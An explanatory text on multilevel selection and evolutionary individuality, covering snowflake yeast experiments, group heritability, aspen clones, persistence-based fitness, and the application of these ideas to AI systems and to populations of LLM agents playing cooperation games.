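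The mats have taken a small step in this direction. With the switch, a line no longer depends on luck to produce both kinds of cell, so part of the life cycle is now encoded in its genes. The protocol limits further progress because the researchers could recognise a stage only if its colonies looked different on a plate. Bacteria with true developmental control would have the same genes in both stages and turn them on and off as needed. Doulcier and colleagues have since designed a version that tests whether cells disperse. They say that lines with developmental control can evolve under it, but have not yet published the results.

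Selection of the second kind clearly operated in these vials, since lines differed in how many mats they founded, offspring mats resembled their parents, and a trait that helped lines found new mats became more common. This happened because the researchers kept the lines separate and replaced those that failed. The experiments do not show that the mats' success was independent of their cells' success over a full life cycle, or that mats would keep founding new mats once the transfers stopped. Such transfers matter less for groups that can split without outside help, such as clusters of yeast that break apart as they grow.

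## Snowflake yeast: when offspring groups resemble their parents

Clusters of baker's yeast can form new clusters by breaking apart, without an experimenter's help. The new clusters closely resemble the old ones, so biologists have used the yeast to measure collective-level heritability, which Baer and colleagues could not detect in their tanks of fish.

### Sixty days of settling

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues started ten populations from one strain of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which normally lives as separate cells. Each population grew in a shaken tube of 10 millilitres until it had about a billion cells. The researchers then let the tube stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom 0.1 millilitre to fresh liquid. They repeated this every day, and after the first week they replaced the wait with a ten-second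 spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to reach the bottom in time.

By day 60, branching clusters that look like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They also evolved in all five populations of a second experiment. In competition, the snowflakes were 34 percent fitter than single cells when each round included settling. Without settling they were about 10 percent less fit, though that difference is uncertain (P = 0.06). The form was stable, since no single-celled strain invaded three snowflake populations kept for 35 days without settling.

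A single mutation can turn single-celled yeast into snowflakes. Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, found altered versions of the gene *ACE2* in five of the ten populations. This gene switches on other genes that separate a daughter cell from its mother. Deleting it from the single-celled ancestor produced snowflakes, and putting one working copy into an evolved strain turned it back into single cells. The other five populations probably reached the same form through other mutations.

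The result also holds in a second yeast species. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (2017) describes a similar experiment with the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, which diverged from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten rounds, or about 70 generations.

### How a cluster breaks

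Yeast reproduces by budding, in which a small daughter cell grows out of its mother. Without *ACE2*, the daughter stays attached, as do her own daughters, so the cluster is a family tree in which each link joins a mother to a daughter. If all cells divide at the same rate, the number of cells x links away from the founding cell after d doublings is d!/(x!(d − x)!). After four doublings, for example, a cluster has 16 cells, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 cells at distances of zero to four links. Ratcliff and his co-authors counted cells in real clusters and found that they fit this pattern well.

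As the cells multiply, they run out of room and press against one another until a link snaps and a branch comes off. In the time-lapse films from 2012, clusters released branches one at a time, and each branch was less than half the size of its parent. Small clusters released none, so a new cluster had to grow before it could reproduce. The researchers compare this growth period to the juvenile stage of an animal.

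Breaking one link also gives every new cluster a single-celled ancestor. The cell at the broken end of a branch is the mother, grandmother or more distant ancestor of every other cell in that branch. A new cluster can therefore start with dozens of cells that all descend from one, as an animal's cells all descend from one egg.

This matters when a mutation arises inside a cluster. Suppose half the cells in a 16-celled cluster descend from one mutant. Whichever link breaks, the branch that comes off is either all mutant cells or all ordinary cells. If the cluster instead released random groups of up to eight cells, only 0.6 percent of those groups would be all mutant. Selection among clusters can act on a mutation more easily when every cell in a cluster carries it.

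The experimenters chose which clusters survived, but they did not design the offspring. In *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity*, a summary of a review he wrote with four colleagues, Ratcliff (2026) argues that groups can get a first life cycle "for free", either from physics, as in snowflake yeast, or from an ecological scaffold, such as floods that disperse cells. This offers a solution to Clarke's chicken-and-egg problem, because the first clusters did not need to evolve a means of reproduction before selection could act on them.

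*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflakes with "floc" yeast, whose cells clump together after they have separated. The researchers selected 40 populations for fast settling over 24 weeks. Settling speed rose 12-fold in the floc populations and only 1.3-fold in the snowflakes. Even so, in the evaluation published with the paper, the editor judged that the models and the mutations gave compelling evidence that growth from one cell favours selection among groups. Settling speed alone cannot show whether it does, because a whole population can settle faster for reasons that have little to do with competition between clusters.

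### Three thousand generations

The clusters kept changing after day 60. *Geometry, packing, and evolutionary paths to increased multicellular size* (2018) reports that their maximum number of cells doubled in seven weeks, mainly because the cells evolved to be longer over about 291 generations. Longer cells leave more space inside a cluster, so it can grow larger before a link snaps.

Ratcliff's laboratory then took 15 snowflake populations through 600 daily rounds, about 3,000 generations. Five populations could not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could live either way. All five that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, while the other ten stayed microscopic. Cells deep inside a large cluster get little oxygen, so large size is a greater disadvantage for yeast that benefits from oxygen. The largest increase in cluster size was about 20,000-fold.

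The five populations with visible clusters first evolved longer cells and then branches that tangled around one another, so breaking one link no longer freed a branch. This may weaken the argument about single-celled ancestry, because a piece that comes off only after several links break could contain several branches, and their nearest common ancestor might have stayed behind in the parent cluster.

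*Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* (2024), a later study of these populations, traces some of their new traits to changes in Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. These changes altered the form of the clusters, which passed the new form on to their offspring.

Settling is an artificial test. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021) describes it as a way to select directly for size and does not claim that it reproduces any natural environment. Predators could favour larger clusters in nature, as they did in *Chlamydomonas*, but the yeast results do not show how often natural conditions favour size so strongly or for so long.

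### The breeder's equation

How far a population changes under selection depends on how strongly offspring resemble their parents. Plant and animal breeders express this as

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average trait of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the slope of the line relating offspring's traits to their parents'. If clusters average 100 cells and the chosen parents average 150, S is 50. The next generation would then average 142 cells with a heritability of 0.84, but only 110 with a heritability of 0.2.

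The same rule applies to groups if h² is collective-level heritability, and it follows from the second-kind version of Price's equation. The covariance between groups' traits and their relative numbers of offspring groups equals S. If offspring groups inherit only the fraction h² of their parent's difference from the average, the transmission term is −(1 − h²)S, and the two terms add up to h²S.

The breeder's equation also assumes that the average would stay the same without selection among groups. In the altruism example, the slope of offspring groups on parent groups is about 1.04 and the selection differential is 0.09, so the equation predicts that the share of altruists will rise by 0.094. It actually rose by 0.05, because selection inside the groups worked against altruists. This error should be small in clusters that descend from one cell, because their members are nearly identical.

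For organisms that reproduce asexually, biologists often use broad-sense heritability, H², the share of total variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. H² equals the slope when offspring trait values are regressed on their parents', if parents and offspring share their genes but not the chance events or surroundings that also affect the trait.

### When groups inherit better than their members

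Several biologists, including Michod, thought that groups had to evolve substantial heritability after they first formed. Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018), in *Trait heritability in major transitions*, challenged this with a model in which each clone, a set of genetically identical cells, forms several groups of equal size. They compared the heritability of a cell's trait, such as its volume, with that of a group trait that adds up or averages the cells' values. The ratio of the two is

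H²(group) / H²(cell) ≈ (A + B + C) / (A + B)

A is the variation among clones, B is the variation among groups of the same clone, and C is the variation among cells of the same group. C lowers the heritability of the cell's trait because a cell that is large by chance does not have especially large daughters. C drops out of the group's heritability because chance differences largely cancel when many cells are added. The ratio is therefore never below 1 in this model, and it equals 1 only when the cells in a group are all alike.

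To see what each source of variation does, suppose the genetic variance among clones is 1. Noise adds a random amount to each cell, and the surroundings add the same amount to every cell in a group.

| Variance from noise between cells | Variance from groups' surroundings | Cells per group | Heritability of the cell trait | Heritability of the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
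| 1 | 0 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Groups have the advantage in heritability because random variation between cells averages out, and more of it averages out in larger groups. Differences in surroundings reduce heritability for both cells and groups, but more so for groups, because an influence that affects every cell in a group cannot average out. Averaging would work the same way for copied teams of AI agents, but only for traits that add up over the members.

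Many group traits are not sums of cell traits, so Herron and colleagues simulated groups of 32 cells for four traits: volume, diameter, swimming speed and the chance of surviving a predator. They tried 1,024 combinations of noise and surroundings for each trait and measured heritability as the slope of the regression of offspring on parent. Volume and diameter were always at least as heritable as cell size. Swimming speed and survival were more heritable than cell size over much of the range, but less heritable when surroundings differed a lot between groups.

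In another simulation, the number of cells varied from group to group, which affects only the group trait. When the standard deviation of cell number was a quarter of the average, the group trait was only about 55 percent as heritable as the cell trait. Snowflakes break at irregular sizes, so this result matters more for them than for algae such as *Gonium*, which tightly control their cell number.

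The model covers groups of clones, so it does not apply to ant colonies, whose members reproduce sexually, or to partnerships between species. It also measures the heritability of traits rather than of fitness. A group can pass on its size faithfully even if size makes no difference to how many groups it founds.

### What the yeast measurements show

In their 2015 paper, Ratcliff and colleagues measured the size at which clusters first released a branch, using one strain from day 14 and one from day 60 of the same population. They made seven time-lapse analyses of each strain. The broad-sense heritability of this size was 0.84, higher than published values for six traits in a colonial sea squirt, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.75.

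The heritability of 0.84 depends heavily on the choice of strains. The later strain reproduced at about 2.5 times the size of the earlier one, and a large difference between strains raises the genetic share of the variation. At 0.84, the genetic variance is about five times as large as the rest. If the strains had differed by half as much, with the same variation within each, the genetic variance would have been a quarter as large and heritability about 0.57. The measurement shows that clusters of the same strain are very similar, but it does not give the heritability of cluster size in an evolving population with many similar strains.

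Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, directly tested the model's comparison between cells and clusters. They deleted one of three other genes to make cells longer, which raised the average ratio of length to width from 1.26 to 1.41, 1.49 or 2.02. They made a single-celled and a snowflake version of each strain, identical except for *ACE2*, and measured 50 cells and 50 clusters per strain. The number of cells in a cluster when it broke rose almost linearly with cell length, from roughly 700 to 2,600 on the fitted line.

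They then drew simulated populations of 1,000 from these measurements, combining three strains at a time in proportions from 2.5 to 95 percent. In nearly all of the mixtures, the size at which clusters broke was more heritable than cell shape, even though the deletions had acted on the cells. The clusters had not evolved since they formed, so this heritability could not be a later adaptation. This is strong evidence, at least for clones, against the view that groups must first evolve heredity. But it concerns only one group trait, and the researchers had chosen deletions that made the strains differ.

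### Counting cells or counting clusters

All the cells in a cluster share the same outcome, which depends on whether the cluster reaches the bottom of the tube in time. To test whether clusters responded to selection as units, the 2012 team gave nine snowflake populations 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle. After 35 rounds, the populations with only 5 minutes settled 20 percent faster than the others. Their clusters also grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing, so selection on whole clusters had changed how clusters reproduce.

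However, strains that settled faster grew more slowly, possibly because cells inside a large cluster get less food. Ratcliff and colleagues found this when they compared how many times early and late strains from five populations doubled in four hours with how fast they settled. Settling speed and the other terms in their analysis explained about half of the variation in growth. Later strains did better on both measures together, so evolution had reduced the trade-off.

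How much large size slows growth may also depend on the yeast's environment. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) reports that clusters a millimetre across keep growing exponentially in unshaken liquid, even though diffusion alone should fail to feed clusters larger than about 0.05 millimetres. Their metabolism makes the liquid flow, which brings them nutrients. On solid medium, where this cannot happen, their growth became linear.

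The 2012 team measured a trade-off between growth and surviving the settling step, which differs from a conflict between the number of cells and the number of clusters. A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Two strains each start a day with 1,000 cells. One forms small clusters that grow fast, and the other forms large clusters that settle well.

| | Clusters of 10 cells | Clusters of 100 cells |
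|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 1,000 cells in 100 clusters | 1,000 cells in 10 clusters |
| After growth | 128,000 cells in 12,800 clusters | 64,000 cells in 640 clusters |
| Share that settles in time | 1% | 10% |
| After settling | 1,280 cells in 128 clusters | 6,400 cells in 64 clusters |
| Growth over the whole day | 1.28 times | 6.4 times |

A biologist who stopped measuring before settling would rank the first strain higher, whether by cells or by clusters. Over the whole day, the second strain ranks higher by both counts, as long as each count is compared with its starting value.

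As with Bourrat's two lineages, the two counts give different results when group size changes. If the second strain's clusters had evolved to reach 200 cells by the end of the day, its 6,400 cells would make only 32 clusters, and the strain would have grown 6.4-fold in cells but only 3.2-fold in clusters. Cluster size rose enormously over the 600 rounds, but a tube can hold only so much yeast, so a strain could take over a tube while leaving fewer clusters than its ancestors had. Counting cells over a full round is the better way to measure which strain is winning, even though the strain wins because of a trait of its clusters.

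Cell death looks like a clearer conflict, because a dead cell leaves no descendants but can help its cluster reproduce. By day 60, strains that settled faster also had more dying cells. Dead cells seem to act as weak links where branches break off. Between days 14 and 60, branches in one population shrank from about 40 to 20 percent of their parent's size, and a cluster can release more branches when they are smaller. When the researchers used acetate to raise the share of dying cells in a day-14 strain from 0.2 to 2.7 percent, its branches fell to less than 30 percent of the parent's size.

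Yet cell death may sometimes increase both counts. In *Geometry shapes evolution of early multicellularity*, Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014) modelled how cells are arranged in a snowflake and found that crowding severely limits the space for new ones. Under selection for particular cluster sizes, a higher death rate could increase the total number of cells as well as the number of clusters. Counting both in living strains over full rounds would be a stronger test than this model.

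Group-level drift still depends on the number of clusters. Biologists measure it with the effective number of collectives, the size of an idealised population of groups that would drift as much as the real one. Ratcliff and his co-authors estimated this number at about 940,000 for one of the strains with the largest clusters at day 60, so luck was unlikely to have the effect it had on the mats, where one lineage filled a block of eight vials. The effective number must have fallen as clusters grew. A population of the ancestral snowflake has about 400,000 clusters, and the same volume of yeast would make only about twenty if each were 20,000 times larger. Real populations of large clusters have more, because they also contain young, small ones, but chance probably plays a much larger part in them than it did at day 60.

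Clusters can also spread when nobody selects for size. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity as a passenger phenotype* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers mixed single-celled and snowflake strains that both lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps to start cell division. They grew the mixtures for more than 100 generations, diluting them every two days with no settling step, and the snowflakes' share increased. The researchers suggest that the cluster form was a passenger, which would make its success a cross-level by-product. Some mixtures started with equal numbers of objects, counting each snowflake as one, and others with equal numbers of cells. If a snowflake has twenty cells, a mixture that is half snowflakes by number of objects is 95 percent snowflake cells by number of cells.

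In the dairy yeast, single cells persisted alongside the clusters for the whole experiment. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis through frequency-dependent physical interactions* (2026) describes one such strain, which cannot form clusters of its own. Its cells grow faster than the snowflakes, stick to them and sink with them. A count of offspring clusters would miss these cells, even though each round of settling carries them into the next tube.

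## Aspen groves and AI systems that are updated: success without offspring

A cluster of snowflake yeast that never broke would keep growing as one group and leave no offspring clusters. Quaking aspen, a North American tree, often grows this way. Its roots spread sideways and send up new stems, which look like separate trees but share the same roots and, apart from later mutations, the same genes. Botanists call the whole plant a clone. Mock, Rowe and colleagues (2008) note in *Clonal dynamics in western North American aspen (Populus tremuloides)* that this spreading lets a clone persist for much longer than its stems.

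Pando, a clone in Utah, covers about 43 hectares and has about 47,000 stems. Its stems live about 110 years on average. Mutations accumulated in its tissues suggest that the clone is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old.

### What the two counts give for a grove

If the stems are members and the clone is the collective, collective fitness 2 is the number of separate groves the clone has founded. A clone can found one from seed, but rarely does. A clone that lasted 20,000 years without founding one would score zero, the same as a seedling that died in its first summer.

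Counting stems gives a low figure too. Pando grew from one seedling to 47,000 stems. If stems have always lived about 110 years, this took at least 109 generations, so each stem left at most about 1.1 successors on average. Once the clone stops expanding, the average is exactly 1, as in any stable population.

It is also unclear whether the stems count as offspring. As long as they share roots, they resemble the branches of one tree. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard accepts that reproductive success, the usual measure, may be adequate once the roots between the stems are cut, but he objects to using it while they are still connected.

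Even a single aspen clone can live for a long time while its ability to reproduce declines. In British Columbia, older clones produce fewer viable pollen grains per stem than younger ones because harmful mutations accumulate. An ancient clone is therefore less able to father seedlings, even though it has outlived most of its competitors.

### Counting what lasts

The biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed treating expansion as a component of fitness, also thought that selection could act on things that do not reproduce. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) quotes his example of a beach. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. As it weathers, the feldspar turns to clay while the quartz grains survive and wash down to the shore, so the remaining grains are more resistant on average. Van Valen called this natural selection in the nonliving world. He conceded that such evolution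 is limited without reproduction, but he still considered it selection.

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), Bouchard proposes measuring fitness by comparing how long lineages last. He starts from ecological fitness, meaning how well an organism copes with its environment. Biologists had usually been able to measure this only indirectly, by comparing numbers of offspring. Bouchard draws on clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems. In his view, a clonal plant adapts through changes that slowly accumulate among its parts, and it has no succession of offspring in which they could accumulate.

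Doolittle's *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* applies the idea to all life on Earth. James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that selection could produce such regulation only if many planets competed and the successful ones reproduced by spreading their life to new planets.

Doolittle's answer relies on clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. It can't have offspring, because any descendant is already part of it, so it can only grow, shrink or die out. All life today descends from a single organism or species that lived at least 3.5 billion years ago. Other organisms lived at the same time, and some of them presumably founded clades that later died out. Those clades were the competitors that Dawkins could not find, and they differed in how long they lasted. Doolittle expects a clade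 to last longer if it has many species that live in different ways and in many places, and that help one another, for instance by recycling nutrients.

Doolittle claims to show only that this makes Gaia possible in theory. He also thinks that chance alone cannot explain why our clade won. That is harder to establish, because only one clade survived, so we cannot compare the traits of winners and losers.

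### Two groves under three counts

The grove most likely to persist may not be the one that grows most or founds the most new groves. Suppose groves A and B each have 10,000 stems. Grove A fills a sheltered valley, so it cannot expand, and it founds no new groves. It has a 90 percent chance of surviving any 1,000-year period. Grove B grows on an exposed slope and has a 60 percent chance. If it survives the first 1,000 years, it doubles to 20,000 stems, which is all the slope can hold. It also founds an average of half a new grove every 1,000 years, and its daughter groves have the same chances of surviving and founding groves as their parent.

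| Expected result | A after 1,000 years | B after 1,000 years | A after 10,000 years | B after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the original grove is alive | 90% | 60% | 35% | 0.6% |
| Stems in the original grove, per starting stem | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| New groves alive | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 |

Grove A always does better on survival and grove B on new groves, but the lead in stem count changes over time. Grove B has more stems after 1,000 years because it has room to double. It can double only once, though, while its higher risk of dying applies in every period, so grove A later overtakes it. Growth therefore predicts a grove's success well only while there is space left to fill.

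The last two rows also depend on where one grove ends. Suppose a landslide cuts through the roots of grove B and leaves 10,000 stems on each side. The same 20,000 stems now form two groves instead of one, so what counted as growth now counts as reproduction.

### Why survival alone builds so little

Bourrat reports two well-known objections. Godfrey-Smith, in his 2009 book on Darwinian populations, accepts that the theory can be stretched to cover things that do not reproduce, but finds this very artificial. Okasha calls sorting among such things weak selection. He thinks natural selection is interesting only among things that reproduce, because only then can it lead to adaptations.

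The beach illustrates their concern. Suppose it begins with 1,000 grains of quartz, which never wear away, and 1,000 of feldspar, and half of the remaining feldspar turns to clay each century. Over three centuries, the share of quartz rises from 50 percent to 67, 80 and then 89 percent. Yet there are still 1,000 grains of quartz, and none is tougher than before. Once the feldspar is gone, all the grains are alike and selection stops.

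Bourrat simulated a population like this. He created 5,000 "survivors", which could not reproduce, and gave each a fixed chance of surviving each step, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. With chances spread evenly over that range, about 410 survivors should remain after ten steps and about 18 after a hundred. Their average chance of surviving the next step should rise from 0.50 at the start to 0.91 after ten steps and 0.98 after a hundred. Selection is clearly acting, but the population dies out, and no survivor has a better chance of surviving a step than the best of the original 5,000.

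New variation does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose each of 1,000 things has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of acquiring one useful trait, and the same chance of acquiring a second. If they reproduce, copies of the first one to acquire a useful trait can fill all 1,000 places, and about one of those copies will then acquire the second trait each century. If they don't reproduce, the one with the first trait has to wait 1,000 centuries on average for the second, and has to survive that long. Others may acquire the first trait in the meantime, but each then faces the same wait, and an eye requires a long series of such steps.

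Bourrat agrees that complex adaptations are nearly impossible among things that survive without reproducing, but only because they are so improbable. They could still arise with luck or an enormous population, so he regards survival alone and ordinary Darwinian evolution as the same process under different conditions. He rejects the charge of artificiality because he thinks a theory of what selection fundamentally is should cover its simplest cases, whatever biologists first used the theory for.

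His other simulations show what reproduction adds. He put one mutant that could reproduce among 4,999 survivors and gave it the highest survival chance and fertility the model allowed.

| What the mutant's offspring inherit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The population died out after about 700 steps |
| Up to a fifth of them inherit the ability to reproduce | The population recovered to full size by about step 100, but the best survivors never exceeded about 5 percent |
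| The same, plus their parent's chance of surviving | The best survivors took over |

Reproduction kept the population going even when offspring did not resemble their parents in survival, but the population improved only when they did. In a further simulation, mutations could change how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce, and that reliability rose from low to almost perfect. Bourrat concludes that selection can produce reproduction and heredity. However, he introduced the first reproducing mutant himself, so the initial step is an assumption.

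### More time to improve

Doolittle's reply concerns things that can change while they persist. In a model he proposed in 2014, a fixed number of entities that don't reproduce go extinct at random times. If nothing can reduce their risk of extinction, the last ones left were lucky. But if an entity can acquire a trait that delays its extinction, the last ones left are more likely to have such a trait. The trait also gives an entity more time to acquire another, whereas in ordinary selection a useful mutation creates more carriers in which the next can occur.

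Suppose that each century an entity has a 10 percent risk of extinction and a 1 percent chance of acquiring a protective trait, and that each trait halves the risk of extinction. The entity has about a 9 percent chance of acquiring the first trait before it dies out. If it does, it has about a 17 percent chance of acquiring the second, and then 29 percent for the third. Out of 5,000 entities, about 22 would acquire all three. If the traits gave no protection, only about 4 would. Improvements can therefore build on one another without reproduction, but this needs a large starting population, and more than 99 percent of the entities die out before acquiring all three traits.

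Doolittle points out that the supply of entities need not run out either, because clades keep producing new subclades, which then compete to persist. A clade gains subclades only when its species split, so this reply depends on reproduction among the members. Bourrat makes the dependence explicit in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* by arguing that the Earth's living system can have adaptations if a suitable process operates at a lower level, such as ecosystems. An aspen clone also depends on a lower-level process, because it persists by replacing its stems.

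Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish two main types of selection for persistence. The first, Doolittle's selection by survival, needs many entities at the start. The second, sequential selection, can work with one. A system that damages its own surroundings collapses and reorganises, and this repeats until it reaches an arrangement that lasts. An observer is then more likely to find a long-lasting arrangement, although nothing has competed with it or copied it.

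### Rainey's three routes

Rainey compared the smooth cells in bacterial mats with transmissible cancers in order to ask whether people and AI could become parts of a new kind of evolutionary individual. Because people made AI, it would be a component that arose within a lineage and later became part of how that lineage reproduces. Rainey describes three ways people and AI could become linked.

AI systems might begin to copy themselves and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people, as separate microbes did with each other in the origin of complex cells. The partners' interests could diverge, so they would need ways to punish cheating or choose between partners. AI could also become part of what parents pass on. If social institutions gave every child an AI system derived from those its parents had used, the person and the system would reproduce together. Rainey considers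 this the clearest candidate for a new individual, because such pairs would vary and produce offspring pairs that resemble them.

The remaining possibility is the closest to present AI. Large systems persist, take in information from their users, and change through retraining and updates, but they do not reproduce independently. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks that current language models broadly fit the description. Like an aspen clone, such a system outlasts its members, because running instances stop within minutes or days and new ones replace them.

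Mutations in an aspen occur regardless of whether they help, whereas developers update an AI system to improve it and keep the improvements in the next version. Rainey calls this process non-Darwinian and compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

The second-kind version of Price's equation, which splits change into selection and transmission, supports this. Suppose three AI systems score 60, 70 and 80 on a test, and an update adds five points to each. If each new version counts as the only offspring of the old one, every system has a relative fitness of 1. The covariance between score and fitness is then zero, and the whole five-point rise in the average comes from transmission. Suppose the company also retires the weakest system. The remaining two score 75 and 85, so the average rises from 70 to 80, with five points coming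 from selection and five from transmission. This selection is of the weak kind, since the number of systems has fallen from three to two.

This calculation treats an update as a single step, but developers often produce several candidate versions, test them and release one. The candidates differ, come from the same parent and have unequal success, so an update may involve brief Darwinian selection even if it looks from outside like one system persisting. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further, treating reproduction, inheritance and populations as only one way for selection to accumulate improvements. Its examples include both clonal organisms and neural networks, the kind of program behind language models. By that standard, a network whose weights improve step by step can undergo cumulative selection without offspring. The disagreement with Rainey is partly about words,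 since he reserves "Darwinian" for populations with reproduction and heredity.

Doolittle's argument that survivors gain time applies even more strongly to updated systems, because each update is meant to be an improvement and doesn't depend on a rare accident. A company can also undo a bad update by restoring the previous version, which is impossible for a collapsed biosphere. But the system depends on people to keep running and repairing it, just as Wade's chosen beetle populations depended on him to survive.

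Rainey is more interested in what these systems could do to human evolution. They could act as ecological scaffolds, as the vials did for the bacterial mats. People would still reproduce, but their success would increasingly depend on how well they worked with the system. He describes an extreme case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Even then, he argues, the system and its users would largely fall short of full Darwinian individuality, because the combination would not reproduce. If developers retrained the system every year, it would change about 25 times in one human generation, so people could adapt only to features that lasted much longer than a single version.

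### Is growth in users or computing power fitness?

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies multilevel selection to companies that use AI. He writes the first-kind version of Price's equation with performance in place of an inherited trait, so its first term is the covariance between groups' performance and their fitness. A group could be a team, a department or a whole firm. He splits the second, within-group term into one part for people and one for AI agents, and adds terms for how the success of each kind covaries with the performance of the other.

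Harré describes better-performing groups as expanding their influence, which they can do without producing offspring groups. The equation can therefore apply to a firm that never founds another, but the measure of fitness then has to be something like survival, growth or influence.

If a researcher measures both performance and fitness by revenue, the first term becomes the covariance of revenue with itself, which is its variance. A variance is never negative, so the equation would seem to show that selection favours better groups no matter what happened. Harré uses different symbols for the two quantities, and anyone who applies the equation also has to measure them separately.

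Growth counts as fitness most clearly when the thing that multiplies carries the type. Every new aspen stem has the clone's genes, and every new instance of an AI system runs on the same weights, so the number of instances is the number of members. Users do not carry the system's weights or instructions, so they are more like the light and soil a grove needs, even if the system's future depends on them.

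Suppose two AI systems each begin the year with a million users and 10,000 running instances. The first becomes faster and attracts two million more users without needing more instances. The second keeps its million users, but they start giving it longer tasks, so it needs 20,000 instances. The first has tripled its users and the second has doubled its instances, but neither has produced another system.

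Computing power is even harder to interpret. A company can use it to run more instances, which adds members; to run a larger model in the same number of instances, which resembles a grove growing thicker trunks; or to train a replacement, which may bring the present system to an end.

Size can also affect fitness without being a measure of it. A company is probably less likely to shut down a system that many people pay for, just as a clade with many species is less likely to go extinct. In that case, the number of users is a trait that affects the system's fitness, which is its survival. To measure the effect, a researcher would need records of many systems, including retired ones, and would have to compare systems of different sizes that were otherwise alike.

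## Language models playing in groups: selection that counts members

Developers can improve an AI system by updating it, but in several recent experiments researchers have used copying instead. AI agents play games or do tasks for points, and the model or prompt behind a successful agent replaces the one behind a less successful agent. When agents play in groups, an agent's score also depends on the other members, so selection can act between groups as well as within them.

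### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users with one AI agent each. Each user had one of three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, group-minded or selfish. Each model had written 512 strategies beforehand for each game and attitude, first in plain language and then as a short program.

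In each generation, the simulation drew 512 random groups of four, so that every agent played four games. A parallel version drew 32 groups of 64. A game lasted 20 rounds, and in each round an agent either cooperated or defected. After the games, each user compared total payoffs with a randomly chosen user and might copy that user's model and attitude. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of copying was 50 percent if the two had earned the same, and 73 percent if the other user had earned the most possible and the copier the least. After copying, the user's agent received a new strategy of the copied type. Occasionally, a model or attitude changed at random.

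In the public goods game, members contribute to a fund that doubles and pays out equally to everyone. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-pool game, members harvest a stock that regrows but can be wiped out by heavy harvesting. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, from 100 runs of each version. Welfare is the population's total payoff, scaled from 0 percent (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best possible).

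| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in the public goods and common-pool games to group selection. When groups are small, some will consist entirely of group-minded agents. If those groups earn much more than the rest, the group-minded attitude can spread even though agents who hold it do worse than selfish agents in mixed groups.

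Small groups only partly protected group-minded users. If payoffs had no effect on copying, random changes between the two attitudes would keep group-minded users at half of the population on average. In the public goods game they stayed below half in groups of four, so selection still worked against them, though far less than in groups of 64. In the common-pool game they ended slightly above half, but selection had mainly spread a model, Gemini, rather than an attitude. Of the users in groups of four, 43 percent were group-minded and used Gemini, and 41 percent were selfish and used Gemini. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, so attitude may have mattered little once Gemini was common.

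Group size can also change what agents do when there is no copying. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify their biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. Willis and colleagues saw something similar in the common-pool game before they added copying, when 64 group-minded Gemini strategies together reached only half of the possible welfare. Selection therefore doesn't explain all of the gap between small and large groups.

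### The public goods game as first-kind selection

Price's equation can show how much of the small-group result could be due to selection between groups. In a group of four, a contributed unit becomes two, and each member receives half a unit. The contributor therefore loses half a unit, while the group as a whole gains one.

Suppose first that the game lasts one round, and that half the agents always contribute their unit while the other half always keep it. In any mixed group, a contributor earns one unit less than a keeper. A group's average payoff is 1 plus its share of contributors, so groups with more contributors earn more. If agents leave copies in proportion to their payoffs, the share of contributors in the population changes as follows.

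| Group size | Variance among groups in share of contributors | Change from selection between groups | Change from selection within groups | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | +0.042 | −0.125 | −0.083 |
| 64 | 0.0039 | +0.003 | −0.164 | −0.161 |

The simulation draws new groups at random from the whole population, as a migrant pool does, so groups differ only by chance. These differences are much larger among small groups. About nine in ten groups of 64 have between 40 and 60 percent contributors, and they earn about the same. Fewer than four in ten groups of four are in that range.

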